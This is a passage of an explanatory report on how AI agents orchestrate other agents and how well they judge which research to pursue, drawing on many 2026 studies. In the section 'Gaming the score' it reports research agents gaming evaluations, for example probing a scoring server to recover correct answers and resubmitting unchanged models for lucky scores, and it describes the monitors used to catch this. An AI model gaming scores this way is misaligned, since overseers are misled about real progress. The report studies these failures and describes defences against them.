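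*SkillsBench* found sizeable gains from curated skills on tasks whose method an author could spell out, but managing other agents seems harder to spell out. In *SwarmResearch* (2026), an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 directs other agents searching for solutions to open-ended problems. With minimal instructions, it launched agents in waves of about four to eight. It usually told them which ideas to pursue and eventually concentrated them all on one approach. The researchers wrote instructions discouraging both habits and encouraging it to look for new approaches when progress stalled. Even with thorough instructions, the managing agent was poor at identifying what was holding the search back and turning it into a specific problem for each agent.

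A skill file can state a rule like "Don't put everyone on one approach" in one line, but finding the current bottleneck takes fresh judgement each time. Opus 4.6 is several releases old, and Groth's experience suggests that newer models have more of this judgement. As recently as October 2025, *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki et al., 2025) described managing complex workflows with many agents as a challenging problem.

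### Agent Management Science

Groth found his structure by trial and error at his own company. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) want to replace this approach with what they call Agent Management Science. They take hypotheses from research on human organisations and test them on agents.

The first test used GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Independent agents solved 35% of them (about 8), a team of four solved 57% (about 13), and a "phased organization" solved 78% (about 18).

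Agents that collaborate can build on one another's progress, which independent agents can't, but they tend to settle on the same idea too early. Lattimer and colleagues call a line of reasoning that a system settles into and doesn't leave an "idea basin". Their phased organisation deals with this by separating exploration from checking. The system keeps exploring alternatives, and when an answer looks promising, a team checks it.

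The model was the same throughout, so the way people arranged the agents mattered. The sample is small, though, and only about five problems separate the phased organisation from the ordinary team.

A stronger model may also need less organising. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model produced 372 results that solve open problems or make substantial progress on them. According to OpenAI, a single agent with a single prompt produced almost all of them. This suggests that the benefit Lattimer and colleagues measured is partly specific to GPT-6.1 Sol, and that the best way to organise one model may be wasted effort with the next, although a count of successes doesn't show whether a team of agents would have solved more.

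In another test, called ProgramLab, Lattimer and colleagues arranged the same ten agents either as one group or as separate teams. The better structure gained up to 13 percentage points, but which one was better depended on the task. Management researchers call this contingency theory, the idea that no form of organisation is best everywhere. A skill that always prescribed separate teams would therefore help on some tasks and hurt on others.

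Lattimer and colleagues also report that two familiar failures of human organisations, groupthink and superstitious learning, occur among agents. Groupthink is the tendency of a close group to agree too soon and stop raising doubts. Agents are prone to it partly because they often go along with what they are told, even when it is wrong.

Superstitious learning means crediting a success to something that did not cause it. Suppose an orchestrator at the shop happens to assign two agents to a checkout repair, the repair goes well because the fault was simple, and the orchestrator adds "always assign checkout repairs in pairs" to its skill. Later agents could not tell from the file that this rule came from a coincidence. An orchestrator that writes its own management skill needs a way to test its lessons, or it will collect more rules like this one.

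### When a team does worse than one agent

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled comparison of team structures. They tested 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every structure had the same tools, prompts and computing budget. This matters because teams usually do more work than a single agent and might perform better for that reason alone.

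They compared one agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the work and combines the results. In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task with one another. A hybrid team has both an orchestrator and some discussion among the workers. The table shows results for the centralised team, which is closest to Groth's arrangement. The changes are relative, so +80.8% means success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

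| Benchmark | Kind of task | One agent | Change with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on websites | 31.8% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench | Common office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Work on a computer's command line | 34.4% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% |

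Across all teams and benchmarks, the average change was −0.3%, but results varied enormously between tasks. Kim and colleagues read the logs to find out why. When a team assessed a merger, one agent could study regulation and news, another the company's official filings, and another the effect on operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to go through the same material in sequence and covered it less well.

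Making a diorite wall in Minecraft takes three steps: look up the recipe, move six blocks into the grid, and craft the wall. The orchestrator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took one lookup and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did necessary work. The task was too small to divide, and the team used up its budget on messages about it.

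Kim and colleagues infer from the data that adding agents tends to make things worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Their own results include exceptions to this rule of thumb. On WorkBench, decentralised teams did 5.6% better than a single agent, even though the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. On Terminal-Bench, a single agent succeeded well under 45% of the time, but adding an orchestrator still made results worse. Whether a job divides into independent parts seems to matter at least as much as the single agent's success rate.

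Their full statistical model picked the best structure for 87% of the combinations they had held back, compared with 20% for a random choice. This is promising for writing a skill that organises agents. However, the held-back combinations came from the same six benchmarks, and the model explained only about 37% of the variation in success. The newest models tested were GPT-5 and its contemporaries, so the 45% figure may also be different for newer models.

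In the study, teams of agents failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. The study also reports that independent teams "amplified" errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, but these figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not how often tasks failed. Kim and colleagues attribute the lower figure for centralised teams to the orchestrator, which checks results before combining them. Error amplification had no significant effect on success once they controlled for other features of coordination.

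This doesn't contradict Groth's experience, because his orchestrators mostly hand out separate jobs, while Kim and colleagues split one job among several agents. An orchestrator might work well for the shop's developer when repairing three unrelated faults at once, but badly when repairing the payment page alone.

Adding agents can become inefficient even when the work suits a team. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) describes experiments where agents built web applications in teams of different sizes. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and token use per agent rose in larger teams as coordination overhead began to dominate. This optimum is for token use only, so a team of a different size may have built the best application.

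### Inspecting, rewinding and branching a run

A managing agent can follow up on work only if it knows what its workers did, and often it has only their own reports. In *Harness as a Language* (2026), a managing agent asked its workers to return a history of their steps. One worker recorded nothing for 15 turns and then handed over a single entry. The worker had passed its task, but from that entry the managing agent would have concluded that the inbox contained nothing to mark, and it would have seen none of the four errors the worker ran into.

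*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) advises managers to ask what evidence agents pass to each other and to pay less attention to comparisons with human teams. A lead agent that reads only summaries can't do much to direct the others, even if the vendor describes the product as a team with a leader.

Yu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Shepherd*, built software that gives a managing agent much better evidence. They call such an agent a meta-agent, meaning one that operates on other agents. Shepherd records everything a worker does in a history similar to the one programmers keep for code. A meta-agent can use it in four ways:

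1. It can inspect the run as it happens. Shepherd records what the worker is about to do separately from the result, so the meta-agent can often step in between the two. Watching doesn't alter the worker's behaviour.
2. It can rewind the run to any earlier point, which restores both the agent and its files exactly.
3. It can branch the run, so that two versions continue from the same point without affecting each other. It can then keep one and discard the other.
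4. It can change the worker's instructions or code before the run continues.

Branching takes about 0.14 seconds, even when the worker's computing environment is several gigabytes in size, because the branches share everything that hasn't changed.

Yu and colleagues first tested live supervision on CooperBench, a benchmark in which agents add two related features to the same software. The workers were copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The supervisor could send a worker advice, restart one worker from the other's current state, or abandon a worker that was stuck.

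| Arrangement | Both features work | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One worker does both features | 57.2% | 28.4 minutes |
| Two workers that can message each other | 28.8% | 19.8 minutes |
| Two workers supervised by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.3% | 21.2 minutes |
| Two workers supervised by Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.7% | 24.2 minutes |

Supervision almost made up for what the workers lost by splitting the job. It didn't beat a single small agent working alone, and it cut the time by only 15% while adding the cost of a much larger model. Opus 4.7 might have done better by writing both features itself, but Yu and colleagues don't report trying this.

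The table also isolates the effect of the model better than Groth's account does, because the two supervisors had the same workers and the same three tools. The better model gained about nine points. Shepherd's tools make good management possible, but a supervisor still has to notice that two workers are about to collide and decide what to tell them.

A second use of Shepherd could help with superstitious learning. When a run fails, the meta-agent suggests a change to the workflow and lists the examples the change should fix and those it must not break. Shepherd rewinds to the first point where the change would make a difference and continues from there. An orchestrator at the shop could rerun the checkout repair with one agent instead of two to see whether the pair had mattered. A human manager can't replay past work this way. This method produced the best workflow on four of five benchmarks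 and took 27% to 58% less time than the strongest competing method.

Yu and colleagues also used a meta-agent during training to choose where to branch a smaller model's attempts. Comparing the branches shows which later choices led to success. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 26.1% to 39.4%, compared with 34.2% after ordinary training. Ordinary training used no branching, so some of the benefit may come from branching itself rather than from the meta-agent's choice of where to branch.

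Shepherd can't undo every action. It can restore a deleted file, and it can reverse a database change if someone has written a procedure for it. But an email takes effect as soon as the agent sends it, so Shepherd can only record it. Yu and colleagues mention safely blocking such actions as a possible future use. At the shop, a supervisor could experiment freely with the checkout code, but a message promising a customer a refund would need a permission rule in the harness.

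### Who designs the organisation

People designed all of these organisations. Groth divided his company into lanes, Lattimer and colleagues took their phases from the literature on human management, and Kim and colleagues chose the five structures they compared. The agents filled the positions and, in those roles, made many decisions about how to divide work and when to step in.

Designers have also restricted what managing agents may do. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes Station, a simulated research community where an agent can become a supervisor after publishing a paper there. The supervisor reviews the other agents' proposals, meets them regularly and holds them to a proposal for at least 60 time steps. It can no longer submit experiments or papers, and its instructions forbid it to propose research directions. This is meant to preserve variety, because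 the agents might otherwise all follow the supervisor's favourite idea. Groth's orchestrators are also barred from building, and the *SwarmResearch* team tried to stop their manager from handing out ideas. Good management of agents may therefore depend partly on rules that a capable manager would not think to impose on itself.

Agents have begun to write some of one another's instructions. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), a meta-agent reads the records of several search agents between rounds, judges their sessions and writes new strategies and skill files for them. It can replace a failing strategy without asking anyone. It has no access to the solutions or to the evaluator, which people control, so it can't change the test used to judge its strategies.

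An organisation also has to decide who may act on an agent's findings. In the company simulated in *MiniCorp* (2026), a quality engineer agent can detect and diagnose defects, but only the supply chain agent can put a batch of products on hold. The two dealt with each other directly and bypassed the chief executive. The company's agents exchanged 15,970 messages in all. Like the number of Groth's commits, that total measures activity, and it doesn't show whether any message changed what the company did.

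The developer at the shop would face the same design choice. A reviewing agent might notice that a repair had removed the billing address check. She would have to decide beforehand whether the agent may block the release, must ask her first, or may only leave a comment that the orchestrator can ignore.

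## Choosing the next experiment

An orchestrator that assigns bug fixes can take them from a list. A research project rarely has such a list, so a large part of directing it is deciding what to try next. For example, a researcher who wants a model to learn more from the same data has to think of possible changes, pick one to test, and judge from the result whether to pursue the idea or drop it. Doing this well takes judgement, which researchers often call taste.

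Research judgement is easiest to measure when the goal is fixed and a program can score the results, as in Karpathy's overnight loop. Several projects in 2026 used such settings to compare agents' choices with those of experienced researchers.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, by having a weak model teach a stronger one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to a team of agents. The student model, which had about eight times as many parameters as its teacher, had to learn which of two chat replies people prefer. It received only the teacher's answers, some of which were wrong.

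If the training method is poor, the student ends up no better than its teacher. This is the floor. The ceiling is how well the student does after training on the correct answers. The score for a method is the share of the gap that it closes:

performance gap recovered = (student's result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the pairs right, and the student would get 80% right after training on correct answers. A method that brings the student to 65% recovers (65 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.25 of the gap.

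Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Each agent proposed its own ideas, ran its own experiments and shared its findings on a forum. One of their simpler methods recovered 0.68 by training the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them in smaller steps.

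The comparison favors the agents, which worked a combined 800 hours and could invent new methods, while the researchers tuned four existing ones. Still, the agents designed every experiment themselves, though people chose the problem, the models, the data and the score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, explains that the team deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure of success and that most problems in the field are messier.

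The agents could also request scores without limit, so they were in effect tuning their methods to the test. Results on other data are more informative. The team applied two of the agents' best methods to mathematics and coding tasks. One recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, where the researchers' methods recovered about half as much. The other recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding performance worse.

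Wen and colleagues tried a method that had recovered 0.78 in the original experiment on Claude Sonnet 4, a production-scale model, using Anthropic's own training systems. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they extracted the larger model's judgements too crudely. That may be right, but they tried only one method and can't rule out a deeper problem.

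### Who should choose the starting point

Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague direction. For example, they suggested that one agent use tools for examining a model's internal workings and that another change how much each training example counts. In a comparison run, nine agents that started without directions soon converged on a few approaches, such as training the student on its own predictions, and made much less progress. They still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had.

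Agents did worse with two kinds of more detailed guidance. The first was a fixed workflow of proposing ideas, planning, writing code and so on. Without one, agents often ran a quick test of an idea's main assumption before committing to a full training run. The second was a set of specific starting ideas that Claude had written in advance, many of which sounded principled but failed in practice. Both findings come from development runs that the team did not repeat at full scale, but they fit the *SkillsBench* result that short, focused skills work better than exhaustive ones. The most useful instruction in April only had to send each agent in a different direction, which would have taken one line per agent.

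By August, people's directions no longer seemed to help. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 trained small models to stop behaving badly in ten ways, including deceiving and flattering users. For each problem, the agents tried to raise a combined score on several public tests. Twenty-eight safety researchers, who had all published a paper on at least one of the problems, contributed 30 ideas. One run started from each idea, and another 30 runs started without a human idea. The two groups did about equally well. Giving the five agents in a team five different human ideas did not help either.

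This doesn't directly contradict the April result, because the two projects compared different things. In April, some agents had nine vague directions between them and others had none. In August, agents started from either one specific idea or an idea of their own. All the August agents began with a shared survey of the literature, which may have supplied the variety that people supplied in April. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from a run on flattery, the agents closed 21% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29%, although one run is weak evidence. The newer model may also have been better at choosing.

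The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which researchers had proposed one, after an average of 6.4 hours. However, the researchers never saw their ideas tested, while the agents tried about 150 methods per problem and could build on the results. The best of 150 noisy scores will also somewhat overstate how good that method is. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison, but as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

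Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may not need taste if they can try enough different ideas. That depends on how long each attempt takes. Training took less than two hours in the April project and about half an hour in the August one. At the online shop, a test of a new payment page might need two weeks of real customers, so the developer could run only 26 in a year and couldn't make up for poor choices by trying 150 designs.

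### Gaming the score

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct and told the student to pick that answer, which made the teacher unnecessary. On the coding task, where the student had to predict whether a program was right, agents ran the program instead.

Agents could use the scoring server to find correct answers. An agent could change its answer to one question, leave the rest alone and see whether the score went up. If it did, the new answer was correct. Some agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. Others trained the same model from many random starting values and kept the luckiest run.

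None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the team patched the old ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified the entries that used these tricks.

Chen and colleagues made cheating harder by having agents submit a trained model instead of answers, hiding the test questions from them, and using a monitor to read each method's code before training began. A model later checked all 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem. The true number may be higher, because the checking model could have missed some cases.

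Agents that choose their own experiments optimize the score harder than a person with a few ideas does. Wen and colleagues expect that designing evaluations agents can't exploit will become the hardest part of this research.

### A second opinion on 129 detours

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of the smaller decisions a researcher makes many times a day. Between January and March 2026, Anthropic's researchers used Claude Code to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic found 129 moments in these sessions when the researcher chose a direction that temporarily led the work astray.

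For each moment, a model proposed a next step based only on the work up to that point. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview won 64%.

The rise is more informative than either percentage. All the models faced the same moments, so the later model probably chooses better next steps in situations like these. With 129 moments, chance alone could shift each percentage by about eight points either way.

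Anthropic measured the 64% at moments when the researcher's choice was known to be poor, so it does not show that the model has better judgement than researchers in general. Anthropic acknowledges that this is not a like-for-like comparison. When it ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

As a rough calculation, suppose every decision is either a detour, where Mythos Preview wins 64% of the time, or a strong move, where it wins 20%. If a share d of decisions are detours, its overall win rate is 0.64d + 0.20(1 − d). This is above one half only if d is greater than about 0.68, so the researcher would have to go wrong in more than two thirds of decisions. Real sessions also include ordinary choices that fall into neither group, and the test provides no win rate for those.

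The test also can't show how the model's advice would have turned out, since nobody followed it. The judge had the results of the researcher's choice but had to guess what the alternative would have produced. The judge is also a Claude model, so it may favour suggestions that resemble its own. The 20% result shows that it doesn't always do so, but a milder bias could remain.

In the test, Anthropic knew which moments were detours because it could see how the sessions ended. A researcher using the model as a second opinion during a session wouldn't know which choices would turn out badly. If they always took the model's advice, they would avoid some detours but also abandon many good moves.

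### TasteVal: experiments per unit of progress

A better test would be to run the experiments that people and models propose and compare the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this with eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and adapting existing models. It split the work between two agents so that coding skill would not be mistaken for research skill. The Researcher, the model or person being tested, describes experiments and interprets the results. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs each experiment and reports what happened, but may not fill in missing research decisions or suggest what to try next.

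Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret, but they published one they didn't use. In it, the Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of raw web pages in nine languages. The resulting model's score is its average prediction error across the nine languages, weighted equally. The pool has nearly 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. In the sample exchange, the Researcher first gives each language an equal share without filtering anything, so the model reads the Zulu text more than four times. Depending on the results, the Researcher might next cut the repetition, filter out spam or give a difficult language a larger share. It has to choose between these options because each experiment uses up part of the budget.

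That budget is 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia processor used to train AI models, with experiments run one at a time. Thinking is free within an overall limit of 120 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn measure judgement by how much of the processor time a Researcher needs to reach a given result:

compute multiplier = hours the expert needs / hours the model needs

The multiplier is the time the expert took to reach the lower of the two final scores, divided by the time the model took to reach it. If the expert takes all 40 hours to reach a score that the model passed after 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model takes all 40 hours to reach a score that the expert passed after 10, it is 10/40 = 0.25. A geometric mean combines the multipliers across tasks, so being four times as efficient on one task and a quarter as efficient on another averages to 1.

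The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They were paid to study the relevant literature before starting, and they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The table shows some of the results, with 95% confidence intervals for the compute multiplier.

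| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Final score relative to the expert's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| Best expert attempt | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

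Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, and it is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above 1. The intervals are wide because results varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but its multiplier barely changes (2.25) when every Researcher is compared on the other seven. The averaging method favoured the experts because it compared their best attempt with the average of a model's six runs. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

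The figure of 2.3 is partly indirect. Once a model passes the expert's final score, a direct comparison shows only how quickly the model reached that score, not how far it went beyond it. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compared the newest models with Opus 5.0 and converted the results using an estimate of how Opus 5.0 compares with the experts.

Before December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled about every three months, with a confidence interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. Final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months across both periods, and Opus 5.5 finished only 14% further above a simple starting solution than the best expert did. The multiplier can grow faster than the scores because it reflects how quickly models reach a given result. Improvements become harder to find late in a run, so a slightly better final score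 can correspond to many saved hours.

### What the experts did differently

The transcripts show at least one habit that models could learn from people. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was luck. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway through, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

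This habit would be easy to put in a skill file as an instruction to measure the noise first and not trust a gain smaller than the noise. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test such an instruction, but they tested a rule in the harness that made Opus 5.0 think more. While an experiment was running, the model could not sit idle until it had written at least 200,000 tokens. It began to predict results, list reasons for stopping an experiment early, and search the literature more widely. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the rule may not have helped. The rule also raised the total cost by 53%.

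Good predictions matter because, by Russell and Wefald's formula, an experiment isn't worth running if its result is already known. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results. The models' accuracy was about halfway between what repeating the last score would achieve and the best that random variation in training allows.

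Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 classify 540 of the models' submissions, and it found none with a component that was missing from the literature. The experts' submissions contained none either. Of these, 72% combined published methods, 20% followed an existing recipe and 8% modified a known component. On these tasks, good judgement consisted mostly of choosing and combining known methods, for experts as well as models. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that the trend may slow if further progress requires new ideas.

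Every task also came with a fast, reliable score, which researchers often lack. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn removed the score and the validation data and told the model only that its work would be scored on a hidden measure. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts in the comparison could see their scores.

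Both models responded by building their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that matched its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 therefore did better partly because it guessed more accurately what the task's designers wanted. That guess could be right or wrong because the designers had already decided what they wanted, which isn't always the case when a researcher chooses among problems with no agreed score.

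## Judging which research is worth doing

Suppose a laboratory can fund only one of two AI safety projects. One would test whether a model can learn to evade the software that monitors it, and the other would look for better ways to catch a model lying. The laboratory has no score that shows which would do more good, and it will never see the results of the project it turns down. Funders in this position usually ask experienced researchers. Testing whether AI can make such choices requires a stand-in for the right answer, and so far researchers have mostly used experts' preferences or the record of what a field has published.

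### TASTE

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used experts' preferences in *TASTE*. They started from 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what questions might have prompted them. Opus then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 such questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each proposal, scored it alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

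The first round of scores was nearly useless as an answer key. When one researcher preferred a proposal, researchers from the other pair agreed only 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that researchers had revised after discussion and held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues kept only these judgements, required the proposals' scores to differ by at least two points, and let no proposal appear in more than ten comparisons. This left 92 pairs of proposals, from 50 proposals in total. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the labels 77% of the time, or between 70% and 82% depending on which surplus pairs they drop.

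The models received the researchers' scoring rubric and both proposals in each pair. Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the label on 60% of pairs at maximum reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about plus or minus ten points, so even 60% is only narrowly better than guessing. The newest models tested were Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6, and nobody appears to have published scores for later ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

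Part of the models' difficulty looks fixable. When two proposals answered the same question, the models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, despite instructions in the rubric not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs from different questions, which implies it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs right. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with researchers.

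### Why experts are an imperfect target

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a model to sort the disagreements by cause. In about a third of cases, a researcher had misread the proposal, both had found it confusing, or one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More careful reading would settle most of these. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and experiments might eventually show who was right. In 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. No experiment would settle that, so when a model's judgement differs from the label, it may just reflect a different weighting of these criteria.

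The filters remove many of these disputes, so the benchmark mostly covers the clearer choices. One researcher supplied about 40% of the labels, and two supplied about 70%. The researchers had also discussed the proposals with a colleague, while the models judged alone. Since nobody carried out the proposals, a model that rightly chose a project the experts had dismissed would lose marks.

In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed five small experiments at a time and ranked them. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and three models judged the results. The judges rated 194 as sound, valuable and new, so the agents had plenty of worthwhile ideas. The experiment an agent ranked first was the judges' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment it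 had proposed first was their favourite about as often, and that was usually an obvious follow-up to the paper.

The agents' ranking was therefore little better, if at all, than the order in which they came up with the ideas. They might have ranked more carefully if the ranking had decided which experiments ran. Kanke's study also has no human baseline, and its measure of value is the judgment of three models, two of which were also being tested.

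### Learning from journals' decisions

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used journals' choices between research ideas as training data. They sorted the journals in eight fields into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited", and turned published papers into short pitches. Each pitch gives the research question and the theory behind it but leaves out the methods, results, authors and journal. The task is to read a pitch and name the tier of the journal that published the paper.

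In management, the researchers fine-tuned several models on 4,479 pitches labelled by tier, then tested them on 120 other pitches, 30 from each tier. They also had 48 journal editors and editorial board members judge the same 120 pitches, and gave 11 frontier models a rubric based on experts' criteria. In a second test, some models had to pick the higher-tier pitch from a pair.

| Judge | Correct tier out of four | Better of two pitches |
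|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 50% |
| 11 frontier models, average | 31.1% | Not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 11 | 38.8% | 77.3% |
| Experts, individually | 36.2% | Not tested |
| Experts, majority vote | 41.6% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning | About 25% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning | 55.0% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-4B after fine-tuning | 59.2% | Not tested |

A very small model beat both the editors and the best general models of March 2026. But the experts' majority vote is a weak measure of expert opinion, because only about three experts rated each pitch and the 41.6% figure excludes 31 pitches on which they tied.

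The last column suggests that the frontier models' judgement was better than their 31% implies. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 barely beat chance at naming a pitch's tier, yet it picked the better of two pitches three times out of four. It could tell which idea was stronger but not where the field drew the lines between tiers. Many of the frontier models also rated pitches too generously. Six of the 11 never put a pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of them in a single tier. Fine-tuning improved GPT-4.1's comparisons by about eight points and its tier labels by about thirty, so probably much of what it learned was where those lines fall.

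### Quality, or what journals accept

The tuned models learned to predict where an idea gets published. Better ideas may well end up in better journals, but a model could also score well by recognising fashionable topics or the way authors write for a leading journal.

Gong and colleagues tested this by shortening the pitches to brief statements of the idea. GPT-4.1 still predicted the right tier 49.2% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so it must have relied heavily on framing and detail that the short version left out. The larger model had learned something about the ideas themselves, although even a short statement reveals whether the topic is fashionable.

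The models trained on management also did poorly in the other seven fields, averaging between 32% and 38%. If they had learned to recognise good research in general, they should have done better, unless good research in a field like psychology looks very different from good research in management.

In another test, Gong and colleagues trained a model on papers from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on papers from after June 2025. It scored 46.7%, against 58.3% for the same model with recent training data, and it put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier. They attribute this to journals becoming more selective as submissions have grown. The model therefore isn't purely measuring quality, since a pure measure of quality wouldn't need adjusting when submissions grow.

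Models without such training seem to have particular trouble judging what a field considers important. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) found that, for 41 accounting papers, a model's correctness scores predicted publication in a top journal, but its originality and significance scores did not. With so few papers, the study could have missed a weak relationship.

### Tacit knowledge

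The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote about tacit knowledge, which people have but can't fully put into words. For example, most people can recognise a friend's face but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to find the friend in a crowd. Gong and colleagues argue that research judgement is similar, and borrow Harry Collins's idea that a group can hold such knowledge. The editors in their study agreed on papers' tiers barely more often than chance, but over many years and thousands of decisions, a field's journals sort papers consistently enough for a model to learn the pattern.

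The frontier models averaged 31% using a rubric much like a skill file, since it contained only what experts could put into words. The tuned models reached 55% to 59% after learning from thousands of past decisions that came without explanations. Gong and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason in words before naming a tier, but it reached only 40.3%. These results fit the economist David Autor's prediction that machine learning would get past the limits of what people can explain by learning from outcomes instead.

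So AI may still be able to learn judgement from people's past decisions, even when those people can't write it down in a skill file. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because a better rubric might have conveyed more of that judgement, though the other prompts that Gong and colleagues tried helped only modestly.

Showing a model a few past decisions may not be enough. Baig and colleagues gave models examples of the researchers' preferences along with the proposals, which helped some models but not others. The models often picked up crude patterns from the examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

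A model trained on the shop developer's past reviews might learn to detect a missing fraud check without her having to explain why it matters. The training would be cheap, since Gong and colleagues spent about $10 per field to tune GPT-4.1-nano. But they had at least 2,094 labelled examples in every field, and one developer might need years to review that many repairs. Most individuals lack the records that large companies and journals have.

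### What the record leaves out

Gong and colleagues warn that their models, which learned from journals' past decisions, may inherit the journals' documented preference for incremental work and established schools of thought. Every pitch in their data came from a published paper, so the models had no examples of ideas that every journal had rejected or that nobody had dared to pursue. If journals began to sort submissions with such a model, its output would influence their decisions, and the next model would learn from those decisions.

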